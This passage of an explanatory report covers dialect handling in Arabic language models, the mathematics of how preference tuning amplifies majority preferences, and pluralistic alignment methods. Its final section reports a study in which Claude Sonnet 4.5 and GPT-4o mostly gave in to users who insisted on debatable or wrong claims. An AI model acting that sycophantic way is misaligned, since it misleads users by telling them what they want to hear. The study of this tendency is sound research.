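The study has several limitations. Travel phrases are short and simple, only a few people wrote the sentences for each dialect, and the models are small or old by 2026 standards. The dominance measure also compares words in the same position in each version of a sentence. In the breakfast question, the second word is "breakfast" in Egyptian but "cost" in MSA. Some comparisons may therefore be between words with different meanings, which could hide a real link to MSA.

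ArabianGPT, a small model trained mostly on Arabic, was the only localized model in the study. It kept the varieties apart until the later layers, where they suddenly overlapped. Training on Arabic may therefore change where the overlap occurs without removing it.

### Separating dialect from MSA

Elshabrawy and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion by changing a model's internal representations instead of only measuring them. They fine-tuned a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to rewrite MSA travel phrases in 25 city dialects, and dialect phrases in MSA. As the model trained, a separate classifier learned which patterns in its internal numbers distinguished MSA from the other varieties. The researchers then added a penalty for those patterns:

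total loss = error in predicting words + 0.01 × strength of the MSA patterns

Training lowers the total loss, so the model had to learn the right words while relying less on patterns typical of Modern Standard Arabic. The researchers updated the classifier regularly because these patterns shifted as the model learned.

The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning. The scores measure overlap with human-written sentences on a scale of 0 to 100.

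| Output | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 16.92 | 21.81 | +4.89 |
| Riyadh | 23.00 | 26.99 | +3.99 |
| Rabat | 19.91 | 20.26 | +0.35 |
| Tunis | 17.94 | 17.78 | −0.16 |
| Algiers | 23.64 | 21.67 | −1.97 |
| Average of 25 dialects | 20.59 | 22.58 | +1.99 |
| MSA (from English) | 18.43 | 15.75 | −2.68 |

Scores rose in 21 of the 25 dialects, but the model became worse at writing Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). The MSA score comes from a different task, translating from English, so it can't be compared directly with the dialect scores. The average dialect score fell slightly for the five cities in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, although their dialects are the furthest from MSA.

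This is an experiment, so it is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, but it involved only one very small model. Elshabrawy and colleagues also report no comparison with a penalty on randomly chosen patterns, so any extra constraint on the model might have helped, whether or not it related to MSA.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that dialects and MSA overlap inside models. Sallouh and colleagues looked for a stronger effect, in which dialect tokens resemble MSA more than they resemble their own variety. A Cairo dialect token could be closer to Cairo dialect than to MSA and still contain enough MSA patterns to make the model choose an MSA word. Removing those patterns would then improve the model's Egyptian, even though MSA was never dominant.

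Some overlap is probably useful too. Elshabrawy and colleagues compared four models before any fine-tuning, and dialects tended to score better when their representations in the early and middle layers pointed in a similar direction to MSA's. The model may have to use the shared meaning of *bkam al-fitar* and *kam taklifat al-iftar* to understand the question, but keep the two apart when it writes. Measuring dominance in Gemma 3 before and after the penalty would test this.

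### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the stages by the strength of the evidence that each one causes a disadvantage for dialects. The evidence in the first four rows comes from controlled changes to the data, the model or the input, and the rest comes from correlations or counts.

| Rank | Stage | Best evidence | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality filtering | The same web collection with and without a block list | Train a model on each version |
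| 2 | Post-training | Preference tuning greatly increased dialect output | Compare translated examples with ones by dialect speakers |
| 3 | Internal overlap with the standard variety | A penalty on MSA patterns improved most dialects in one small model | Penalize random patterns, and use larger models |
| 4 | Tokenization | Reading by character did not consistently change the accuracy gap | Train models with different tokenizers |
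| 5 | Language identification | Lower scores for pages in African American English | Count the pages lost at the thresholds developers use |
| 6 | Human labelling | Lower agreement on dialect texts in 8 of 12 datasets | Have native speakers label the same texts |
| 7 | Web collection | Counts of what collections contain | Add conversational text and retrain |
| 8 | Choice of tests | Little dialect in collections that favour educational text | Select training data with and without a dialect test |

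Filtering ranks first because the block list certainly affected the data, although no one has yet measured its effect on a finished model. Tokenization ranks above language identification because Yang ran a controlled test of it, but the result suggests that it isn't a major cause, at least when a finished model reads a question.

Post-training is the most practical place to start for a developer adapting an existing model. The original training data has already been filtered, but the developer can still choose who writes the post-training examples and which variety of the language they use.

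## What happens to minority preferences when a model is trained on an average?

Preference tuning can amplify a modest majority preference among the people who judge a model's answers. When 70 percent of judgements favour one answer, the tuned model may give that answer more than 99 percent of the time. This follows from the mathematics of the standard method, so it can happen in both general and localized models, even if nobody intends to exclude the minority's preference.

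### From judgements to scores

Suppose someone asks an Indonesian model what to serve at a wedding. Answer A follows the majority's custom and answer B follows a minority's. The developers show both answers to a pool of annotators, and a share p of the judgements favours A. From these judgements they train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the chance that one answer beats the other:

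P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Training moves the scores until the predicted chance equals the observed share, p. Dividing A's chance of winning by B's then gives exp(r(A) − r(B)) = p ÷ (1 − p), and so:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

If p is 0.7, the difference in scores is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. The scores still reflect the minority's preferences at this stage, because anyone could calculate the 70–30 split from that difference.

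### From scores to answers

The developers then tune the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. A number b (β in most papers) sets the strength of the penalty. If q is the probability of answer A after tuning and q₀ was its probability before, training looks for the q that gives the highest value of:

q × r(A) + (1 − q) × r(B) − b × [q ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀))]

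The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At the highest point the slope is zero, which means that:

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = ln(q₀ ÷ (1 − q₀)) + (r(A) − r(B)) ÷ b

Putting in the difference in scores from the first step gives the result:

odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/b)

When b is 1 and the model started with equal odds, it reproduces the split in the judgements. When b is smaller, the exponent is larger than 1, so the majority's lead grows. The table shows how often the tuned model gives answer A if it originally gave A and B equally often.

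| Penalty strength b | 30% of judgements favour B | 10% of judgements favour B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | Over 99.9999% |

With a 70–30 split and b at 0.1, the model gives the minority's answer about once in 4,800 attempts. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They show that without any penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51 percent. The same concentration can occur when a program marks answers right or wrong. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that in this case a weak penalty will push a model towards ever fewer of the valid answers.

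The result also depends on the starting model. Suppose 70 percent of Egyptian annotators prefer replies in Egyptian Arabic, but the starting model replies in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) 99 percent of the time. With the penalty weight b at 1, the tuned model still uses MSA about 98 percent of the time. With b at 0.1, it uses Egyptian Arabic about 98 percent of the time. A weak penalty therefore lets a local majority's preference replace a default that the starting model learned elsewhere, but the tuned model then rarely uses MSA, which 30 percent of the annotators preferred.

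Such lopsided starting points seem to be common. When Xiao, Li and colleagues drew two answers to the same question from Llama 2, the model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability. They suspect this is partly because longer answers are less probable.

### Who judges, and what they see

The right-hand column of the table also shows the effect of recruiting an unrepresentative mix of annotators. Suppose 30 percent of the population prefers answer B but only 10 percent of the annotators do. With b at 1, the model gives B 10 percent of the time instead of 30, entirely because of recruitment. With b at 0.1, the model would give B only 0.02 percent of the time even if the annotators were perfectly representative. Recruiting more annotators who prefer B would hardly help unless they made up close to half of the pool.

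Settling disagreements by majority vote can remove some minority preferences from the data before training starts. With three annotators for each pair of answers, a 70–30 split in preferences becomes 78–22 in the training data. With b at 0.5, the tuned model then gives the majority's answer 93 percent of the time, up from 84. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the disagreements reduced toxic output about 53 percent more than majority voting did. This result concerns safety, but it suggests that the disagreements contained useful information.

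Annotators can also choose only between the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 models. If developers use such models to write the candidate answers, both answers may follow the majority's custom, which leaves a minority annotator no way to show a preference for anything else.

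### Counting preferences without weighing them

Preference judgements record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them, so a model trained on them doesn't quite learn an average of what people want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Tuning therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly but greatly disadvantages the students who need the money.

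Suppose 80 percent of students are 1 point better off without the grant information, while the other 20 percent are 10 points better off with it. Including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But 80 percent of the judgements favour leaving it out, so the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with the lower average benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call a user's income "hidden context" because it affects the judgements but isn't given to the reward model. Ethnicity, religion and first language are usually hidden too. The researchers prove that when there are many possible answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to each of the others.

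This rule can favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. For example, three ethnic groups might make up 40, 35 and 25 percent of the annotators. Each prefers its own wedding dish, then a bland answer such as "rice with side dishes", and ranks the other two dishes equally last. Compared with each dish in turn, the bland answer is preferred by 60, 65 and 75 percent of annotators, an average of 67 percent. The largest group's dish averages only 50 percent, if annotators with no preference split evenly. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model that maximizes average preference may suit no one in particular.

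People can also be in the minority on several matters at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of someone who differs from most users on formality, detail and style of communication. If each of these is an independent 70–30 split and b is 0.5, a person in the majority on all three gets a fully suitable answer 60 percent of the time, while a person in the minority on all three gets one about 0.4 percent of the time.

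### When the calculation fails

The formula gives the result of training that reaches its optimum, but real training often stops earlier. It also holds only if the reward model has learned the difference in scores correctly. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out that when the reward model is wrong, b can act as a correction. If the reward model learned a difference of 0.085 instead of 0.85, setting b to 0.1 would bring the model back to 70–30. Knowing b alone is therefore not enough to tell how much of a minority's preference has survived.

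An exception is that a minority answer can win when the prompt reveals the user's group. For example, the reward model can learn a separate preference for questions about Batak weddings, as long as Batak annotators judged some of them. p is then the share among those judgements, and the Batak answer can win. This fits the earlier finding that general models did about equally well for each region of India when the question named the region.

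Sorting the judgements into groups afterwards is much harder. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that developers may have only one comparison from each person and no label identifying them, so the groups can't be worked out. A single set of scores also may not fit a mixed population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that even if the Bradley-Terry formula describes each individual correctly, it may not describe the population as a whole.

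### An experiment with two groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to a minority as its share of the judgements shrinks. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different tastes, trained a single reward model on both groups' judgements and used it to tune Tulu 2, a general model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 then took each group's point of view and compared the tuned model's answers with those of the starting model.

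| Ratio of majority to minority | Reward model predicts majority's choice | Reward model predicts minority's choice | Majority prefers tuned model | Minority prefers tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority occurred at a ratio of 2:1, when the minority still supplied a third of the judgements. The reward model was then slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting what the minority would choose. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 reduced its accuracy for the minority by only another 7 points.

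The comparisons of finished models used only 50 prompts, so any single percentage could be off by several points. But Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the test with two more pairs of groups. In all nine tests with unequal groups, the majority preferred the tuned model, while the minority preferred the starting model in eight. Tuning therefore widened the gap between the groups.

They also prove that the smallest possible loss for a group grows as its share of the judgements shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairer reward models, assumes this problem exists and calls a reward model trained on mixed data "majority-oriented". Simulations of groups with sharply opposed tastes may exaggerate the problem, though. Real ethnic or religious groups agree on many questions, and on those a minority loses nothing when the model follows the majority.

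### Tuning a model on a country's values

The experiments so far concern general models. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) localized a model by tuning it on the values of one country at a time. They wanted better data than existing collections offered. PRISM, a well-known set of preference judgements, covers 75 countries, but more than 40 percent of its participants came from the United States and Britain, while nine came from India and one from Malaysia.

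PLURAL starts from the Integrated Values Survey, in which trained interviewers questioned nationally representative samples totalling 156,658 people in 92 countries between 2017 and 2022. Agarwal and colleagues kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient. They then chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.

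For each person and question group, a language model wrote five everyday dilemmas in English, each with one answer that fitted the person's survey responses and one that went against them. The paper reports about 500,000 examples, although five dilemmas for each of 2,000 people and 41 question groups would make 410,000. In a hand check of 50 examples, 98 percent were faithful to the survey responses. Some dilemmas contained errors, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

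The researchers tuned separate versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model but is designed to produce the same final odds, and set b to 0.1. The models then answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini placed each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers compared the models' averages with each country's scores in GLOBE, an unrelated study that rated 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as competitiveness and respect for hierarchy.

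Tuning brought the model closer to all five countries, reducing the average error by between 15.7 percent (Japan) and 27.7 percent (India). Telling the original Llama which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3 percent. But the tuned model's answers about gender equality barely changed, perhaps because matching some countries better would mean endorsing unequal rights, which Llama's safety training discourages.

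In a blind test, people in three countries compared answers from the tuned and original models. They picked the tuned model's answer as more typical of their country 72 percent of the time in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the contrast would be weaker in ordinary use.

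Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators which answer was "more typical of values commonly held" in the country, so a Muslim in India could honestly choose an answer that reflected Hindu norms. They also asked which answer was closer to the evaluators' own values, but don't report those results because the sample was too small to represent each population. Of the 68 Indian evaluators in the study's two comparisons, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

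### Why the tuned models resemble each other

Although each model moved towards its own country, the five remained very similar. On the GLOBE scale, the countries differ from one another by 0.494 points on average, but the tuned models differed by only 0.089, about 18 percent as much.

The formula suggests one way this could happen. For example, 80 percent of people in one country and 60 percent in another might prefer answer A. With equal original odds and b at 0.1, a model tuned for the first country would give A almost 100 percent of the time, and a model tuned for the second would give it 98 percent of the time. The 20-point difference between the countries shrinks to less than 2 points between the models. But if the two majorities prefer different answers, the same process exaggerates the difference, so it can't explain the similarity on every question.

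The models may also have needed more training. Agarwal and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the preferred answers. This preserved 23 percent of the variation after one pass through the data and 30 percent after two. The second pass made more difference than the change of method, which suggests that much of the similarity came from what was left of the original Llama. Repeating the experiment with several values of b and longer training would help distinguish between the explanations.

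### Could PLURAL show how minorities fare?

PLURAL's target is the country's average, and its published results have no breakdown by group. The GLOBE scores can't show differences between groups either, because they give one profile per society. They also come from middle managers, who are hardly typical of a population. Agarwal and colleagues found that the respondents in their data differ from one another about as much as those in the original survey, so the training data kept the variety within each country. This doesn't show that the tuned models kept it too.

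The data would support some tests by sex, age or education. Researchers could set aside some respondents, tune the model on the rest, and count how often the model favours answers that fit the survey responses of each person set aside, before and after tuning. Comparing the results for older and younger people, for example, would give a majority gap before and after localization. Many of the dilemmas mention the person's age or job, so the test would also need versions without those details. Otherwise the model could adapt its answer to a group revealed in the prompt.

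Ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities are harder to study, because the researchers did not use those characteristics when choosing the 100 people per country. A random sample of 100 Indians would contain about 14 Muslims, but the number could easily be 8 or 20. If a group makes up 1 percent of a country, a sample of that size has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from it. Nearly every country in the full survey has at least 1,000 respondents, so using all of them would allow a reasonable test for groups of around 10 percent. A sample of 1,000 would still include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1 percent of the country.

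### The case for and against national averages

For people outside the United States, the alternative to a model trained on their own country's average is often one that reflects another country's. Agarwal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that regional models could be fluent in local languages but still reflect American values. Training on a national average may therefore be an improvement even for minorities. Suppose a model rates the importance of obeying one's parents at 3 out of 7 by default, the national average is 6 and a minority's average is 5. Moving the model to the national average reduces its error for the minority from 2 points to 1. If the minority's average were 4, the error would rise from 1 to 2. The minority benefits only on questions where its average is closer to the national average than to the foreign default.

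*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that tuning a reward model to one country helps it predict that country's preferences. The researchers tuned a general reward model separately for each of seven countries, using PRISM judgements from that country. Average accuracy in predicting a country's judgements rose from 58.6 to 62.1 percent. Mexico gained most, from 51.6 to 60.9 percent, while South Africa fell from 64.1 to 61.8. The paper reports accuracy only for each country as a whole, so whether minorities in Mexico shared in the gain is unknown.

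National averages also have practical advantages. If a developer bases a model on a published survey, anyone can look up what people said and object when the model departs from it, which is much harder with judgements from anonymous annotators. The model also doesn't need information about a user's religion, caste or ethnicity, which matters to groups with reason to fear surveillance, such as the Roma. For some questions, a single answer may be better. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* mentions cases where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

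Even an accurate average can reproduce injustice. If a survey respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL's data contain arguments for that view. In a country where most people share it, a woman asking for career advice could be better off with a model that keeps its foreign default values. Agarwal and colleagues leave such conflicts for others to resolve. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that engineers alone can't resolve them, because a model is always aligned for particular people and puts others at some disadvantage. On this view, affected communities need a way to contest the values a model is aligned to, and publishing the survey doesn't give them one.

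Most of these defences also assume that the finished model reflects the average. If 70 percent of a country holds one view and 30 percent another, a model tuned with a weak penalty may give the first view almost every time, which misrepresents the country as well as the minority. Raising b to 1 could restore the proportions, but each user, whatever their group, would then get the majority's answer at random 70 percent of the time, and the model would keep more of its foreign tendencies. A developer who wants to represent a country should at least compare the finished model's answers with the full spread of survey responses, not just the average.

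## Can pluralistic alignment represent groups within a country?

Pluralistic alignment means training or designing a model to represent several sets of values instead of one average. It can represent groups within a country, but only if developers include them and have data about them. So far, researchers have tested it mostly on general models.

### One question, three kinds of answer

Suppose people in a country disagree about where a newly married couple should live. Half say with the husband's parents, 30 percent say in a home of their own and 20 percent say with the wife's parents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three things a model could do with such a disagreement:

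| Kind of pluralism | Aim | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Show the range of reasonable views | Describes all three customs and the reasons people give for them |
| Steerable | Answer from a requested view | When asked for the view of a community where husbands move in with their wives' families, recommends the wife's parents |
| Distributional | Match how often people hold each view | Over many conversations, recommends the husband's parents 50 percent of the time, a separate home 30 percent and the wife's parents 20 percent |

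The first kind takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An Overton answer includes the smallest group's custom even if the user doesn't ask for it. But somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and the majority may not consider a minority's custom reasonable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several views in one answer.

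Steerable pluralism helps people who name their community, but it doesn't change the default answer for everyone else. A distributional model may give each user a single answer chosen partly by chance, so it is better suited to estimating public opinion than to giving advice.

### Whose judgements count?

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) surveyed 70 works in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, published in October. They argue that developers who choose one of these aims must also say whether the model should match the judgements of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

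A model can match a country and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with invented numbers, applied here to a country with two equally large groups:

| Share who favour a separate home | Group 1 | Group 2 | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's answers | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The model's national error is zero, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Errors about small groups can be even harder to detect from a national score. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, a model could be wrong about every member and change the national percentages by at most 2 points.

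Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that stated both an aim and a set of real people to compare the model with. This table shows how many works fall into each combination, with some counted more than once:

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

PLURAL, which tuned models on national values, is one of the seven steerable studies of countries. The survey counts a study under "subgroup" only if it compared the model with the subgroup's own judgements. A study that only mentions religion or age in a prompt doesn't qualify.

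### Raising the score of the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed after showing how a single reward model fails minorities, changes the goal of preference tuning. Instead of maximizing one score for everybody, it maximizes the score of whichever group is currently worst off:

goal = the highest possible value of min over groups (average reward for the group − b × distance from the starting model)

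Here b is the penalty strength, as in ordinary preference tuning. The method works as follows:

1. Create one reward model for each group that the developers expect to find.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the judgements of its own annotators. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Score the language model's answers with every reward model, and find the group with the lowest score.
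5. Adjust the language model to raise that group's score, then return to step 4.

Developers need to know which judgements came from the same person, but they don't need to know that person's ethnicity or religion. They also need to keep the examples on which people disagree. Bao and colleagues point out that alignment datasets often filter out such examples. Groups inferred from these judgements share preferences about answers, so they may not correspond to ethnic or religious communities.

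In the experiment where GPT-4 simulated the users, the method sorted every user into the right group after four rounds. The table compares the method with tuning on a single reward model, showing how often (in percent) the two groups preferred each tuned model to the starting model.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
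| 1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF did better than the single reward model for both groups in every pair. Its training data seems to have contained equal numbers of users from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and its lead is smaller there. For the majority, it scored at most about a point below the best score the single reward model reached at any ratio, a difference that could be chance.

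The majority could lose much more when the groups want incompatible things. For example, answer A might be worth 10 points to each person in a 90 percent majority and 2 points to each person in the minority, while answer B is worth 6 and 5. MaxMin-RLHF selects B because the worst-off group gets 5 points instead of 2. Compared with A, each person in the majority loses 4 points, and each person in the much smaller minority gains 3.

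Groups' scores are also hard to compare, because preference judgements determine only the differences between a group's own scores. Adding 5 points to all of one group's scores would not change its predicted choices, but it could stop the method from treating that group as the worst off. Developers therefore have to put the scores on a common scale, and their choice of scale affects which groups get help.

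Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) report in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the method also works poorly for small minorities. They repeated one of the original experiments, in which the majority liked positive film reviews and the minority liked short ones. The minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before its results came close to the majority's. The minority's reward model learns only from the minority's judgements, and its expected error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number. If a group supplies 200 of 10,000 judgements, its error could be about seven times as large as that of the group supplying the other 9,800.

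Mukherjee and colleagues reduce this problem by using everyone's judgements to learn which qualities people value in an answer, such as clarity or politeness, and using each group's own judgements only to learn how much that group values each quality. The tuned model's win rate in comparisons was up to 20 percent higher than with MaxMin-RLHF. The method helps most when groups have a lot in common. A custom found only in one small community would still have to be learned from that community's few judgements.

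### Combining models of different communities

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) leaves the main model unchanged and surrounds it with smaller models, each fine-tuned on text from one community. When a user asks a question, every community model writes a comment. What happens next depends on the aim:

- For Overton pluralism, the main model summarizes all the comments.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested view and bases its answer on that.
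- For distributional pluralism, it reads each comment separately, calculates how likely it is to give each answer, and averages the results according to the communities' shares of the population.

Suppose two communities make up 70 and 30 percent of a country. If the main model favours a separate home with 90 percent probability after the larger community's comment and 20 percent after the smaller community's, the average weighted by population is 69 percent (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2).

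This method requires text by or about each community, but no preference judgements. The majority loses little, because its own community model stays the same when developers add another. However, running several models for each question takes more computation for everyone, and Overton answers may be longer.

The original six community models were trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, mostly American. Using them reduced the error in predicting national survey answers by 25.8 percent for the United States but only 9.3 percent for Nigeria. Adding a model of Asian culture then reduced the error for Japan and India by an average of 5.2 percent, and adding one of African culture reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 percent. Because each added model covers a whole continent, these results don't show whether the method works for groups within one country.

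A community's views can be left out of the answer even when it has its own model. An automatic check found that only 51.2 percent of the community models' comments were reflected in the main model's final answers. A community with no model has even less chance, since Wu and Bodhwani point out that no choice of weights can restore a view that none of the models supplies. Letting groups add their own models also has risks, because a hateful fringe group could add one.

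### Simulating a country's demographic groups

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, propose a method that needs neither community text nor preference judgements. Published in September by a team with the same lead author as the survey, it has a model imagine members of many demographic groups and combines their answers. Given a survey question and a country, it works like this:

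1. A model decides whether education, religion and ethnicity matter to the question. Age and gender are always included.
2. The program lists every combination of the chosen characteristics. It estimates each group's share of the population by multiplying national percentages, as if the characteristics were unrelated.
3. It removes groups with an estimated share of zero, and a model removes any others it considers implausible.
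4. For each remaining group, a model invents a typical person and writes one to three different opinions that such a person might hold.
5. The main model answers the survey question from each of these perspectives, giving a probability for every option.
6. The program averages the probabilities within each group and then across groups.

Step 3 can remove groups that exist in the country. One of the paper's examples is a question to Belgians about Germany's influence in the European Union. After filtering, 29 groups remain, and the four Muslim ones include only people aged 15 to 64 without higher education. The filter had removed Muslim graduates and Muslims aged 65 or over, although Belgium has both.

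Wu and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,088 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. Pairing each question with each country that answered it gives 28,763 cases across 131 countries. In 57 percent of these cases, no answer had more than 60 percent support, so disagreement within countries is common.

They measured error with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the predicted percentages, Q, with the survey's percentages, P. It first averages the two to get M and then uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, to measure how far each is from that average:

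distance = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M))

Identical percentages have a distance of 0. If a country is split 50–50 and the model predicts 80–20, the distance is about 0.27 with logarithms to base 2, or 0.23 with natural logarithms. The table shows the average errors for four general models:

| Model | Prompt naming only the country | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
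| Phi-3.5 (4 billion) | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 (15 billion) | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

Demographic Pluralism had the lowest error with every model. But these scores are for whole countries, so errors about different groups within a country could cancel each other out.

### Testing the groups themselves

Wu and colleagues therefore went back to individual responses in the Pew surveys from 2002 to 2022 and the latest wave of the World Values Survey. For each simulated group, they looked for respondents who matched it on whichever of age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity the method had used, and calculated how those respondents had answered. They could do this for 724,395 groups, or 78.9 percent, counting each group once per question. The rest were in 17 countries without public data on individuals.

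They then compared the full method with a version that gave each group only one perspective. Both versions used the same groups, characteristics and main model, Qwen2.5, and weighted all groups equally.

| | Country error | Group error |
|---|---|---|
| One perspective per group | 0.314 | 0.381 |
| Several perspectives per group | 0.211 | 0.267 |
| Reduction | 32.9% | 29.9% |

The reduction is nearly as large for groups as for countries, so the country-level improvement did not come only from errors cancelling out. This is good evidence that a model should not treat everyone in a group as having the same opinion. The comparison doesn't show how much the demographic information helped the groups, because both versions had it. With several perspectives, the error was still about a quarter larger for groups than for countries.

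The average also doesn't show how the smallest groups fared, and surveys may have too few respondents to measure this. The method creates about 32 groups per question in an average country, so a survey of 1,000 people would have about 31 respondents per group. With so few respondents, an evenly divided group could easily appear split 65–35. Wu and Bodhwani recommend publishing the number of respondents behind each estimate. They also suggest stabilizing estimates for small groups by using data from larger ones, though this assumes that the groups are alike in some ways.

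The method can only represent groups defined by the characteristics on its list, which doesn't include language, region or caste. It could therefore treat a Tamil speaker and a Hindi speaker as the same if their listed characteristics match. A developer could add language, but each new characteristic would leave fewer respondents in each group.

Demographic prompts can also produce stereotypes. Suppose a model estimates by default that 50 percent of people support a policy, but raises this to 95 percent when the prompt names a religious minority. If 60 percent of the minority actually support the policy, the prompt has moved the estimate in the right direction but increased its error from 10 points to 35. Tests can also check for stereotypes by including questions on which the groups hardly differ. If the model still gives different answers for each group, the difference does not reflect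 their real opinions.

Giving every group equal weight produced the lowest errors overall, but it can misrepresent the majority. In the Belgian example, Muslim groups would supply 14 percent of the combined answer, although Muslims make up about 6 percent of the population, judging by the national figures used in the paper. Weighting groups by size would be easier to justify and barely less accurate. With Qwen2.5, it raised the country error from 0.268 to 0.275.

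The method is also slow, taking about 17 hours on one processor to work through all the cases, roughly as long as Modular Pluralism. Wu and colleagues found that keeping only the five highest-weighted perspectives still gave lower country errors than Modular Pluralism in most tests. But this shortcut discards the smallest groups first, and leaving them out would hardly change a country-level score.

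### Agreeing with each user

A model that adapts its views to the user may simply tell people what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. It might agree with one user that couples should live with the husband's parents, and with the next that they shouldn't. Its answers across all users could closely match the country's opinions even though nobody hears a view other than their own. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that measures of pluralism miss this because they assess a model's answers as a whole rather than what happens within a conversation.

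In each of 198 short test conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o, the user made a claim, most often a debatable or wrong one, and then insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude moved towards the user's view 73.2 percent of the time and GPT-4o 81.4 percent. Human annotators judged that only 18.4 percent of Claude's changes of position, and 11.2 percent of GPT-4o's, had a good reason.

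The researchers wrote the conversations to put pressure on the models, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The annotators also had to count unclear cases as giving in. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about what counts as a good reason, and that their scoring could undervalue reasons drawn from Indigenous traditions or lived experience. Both models now have successors.

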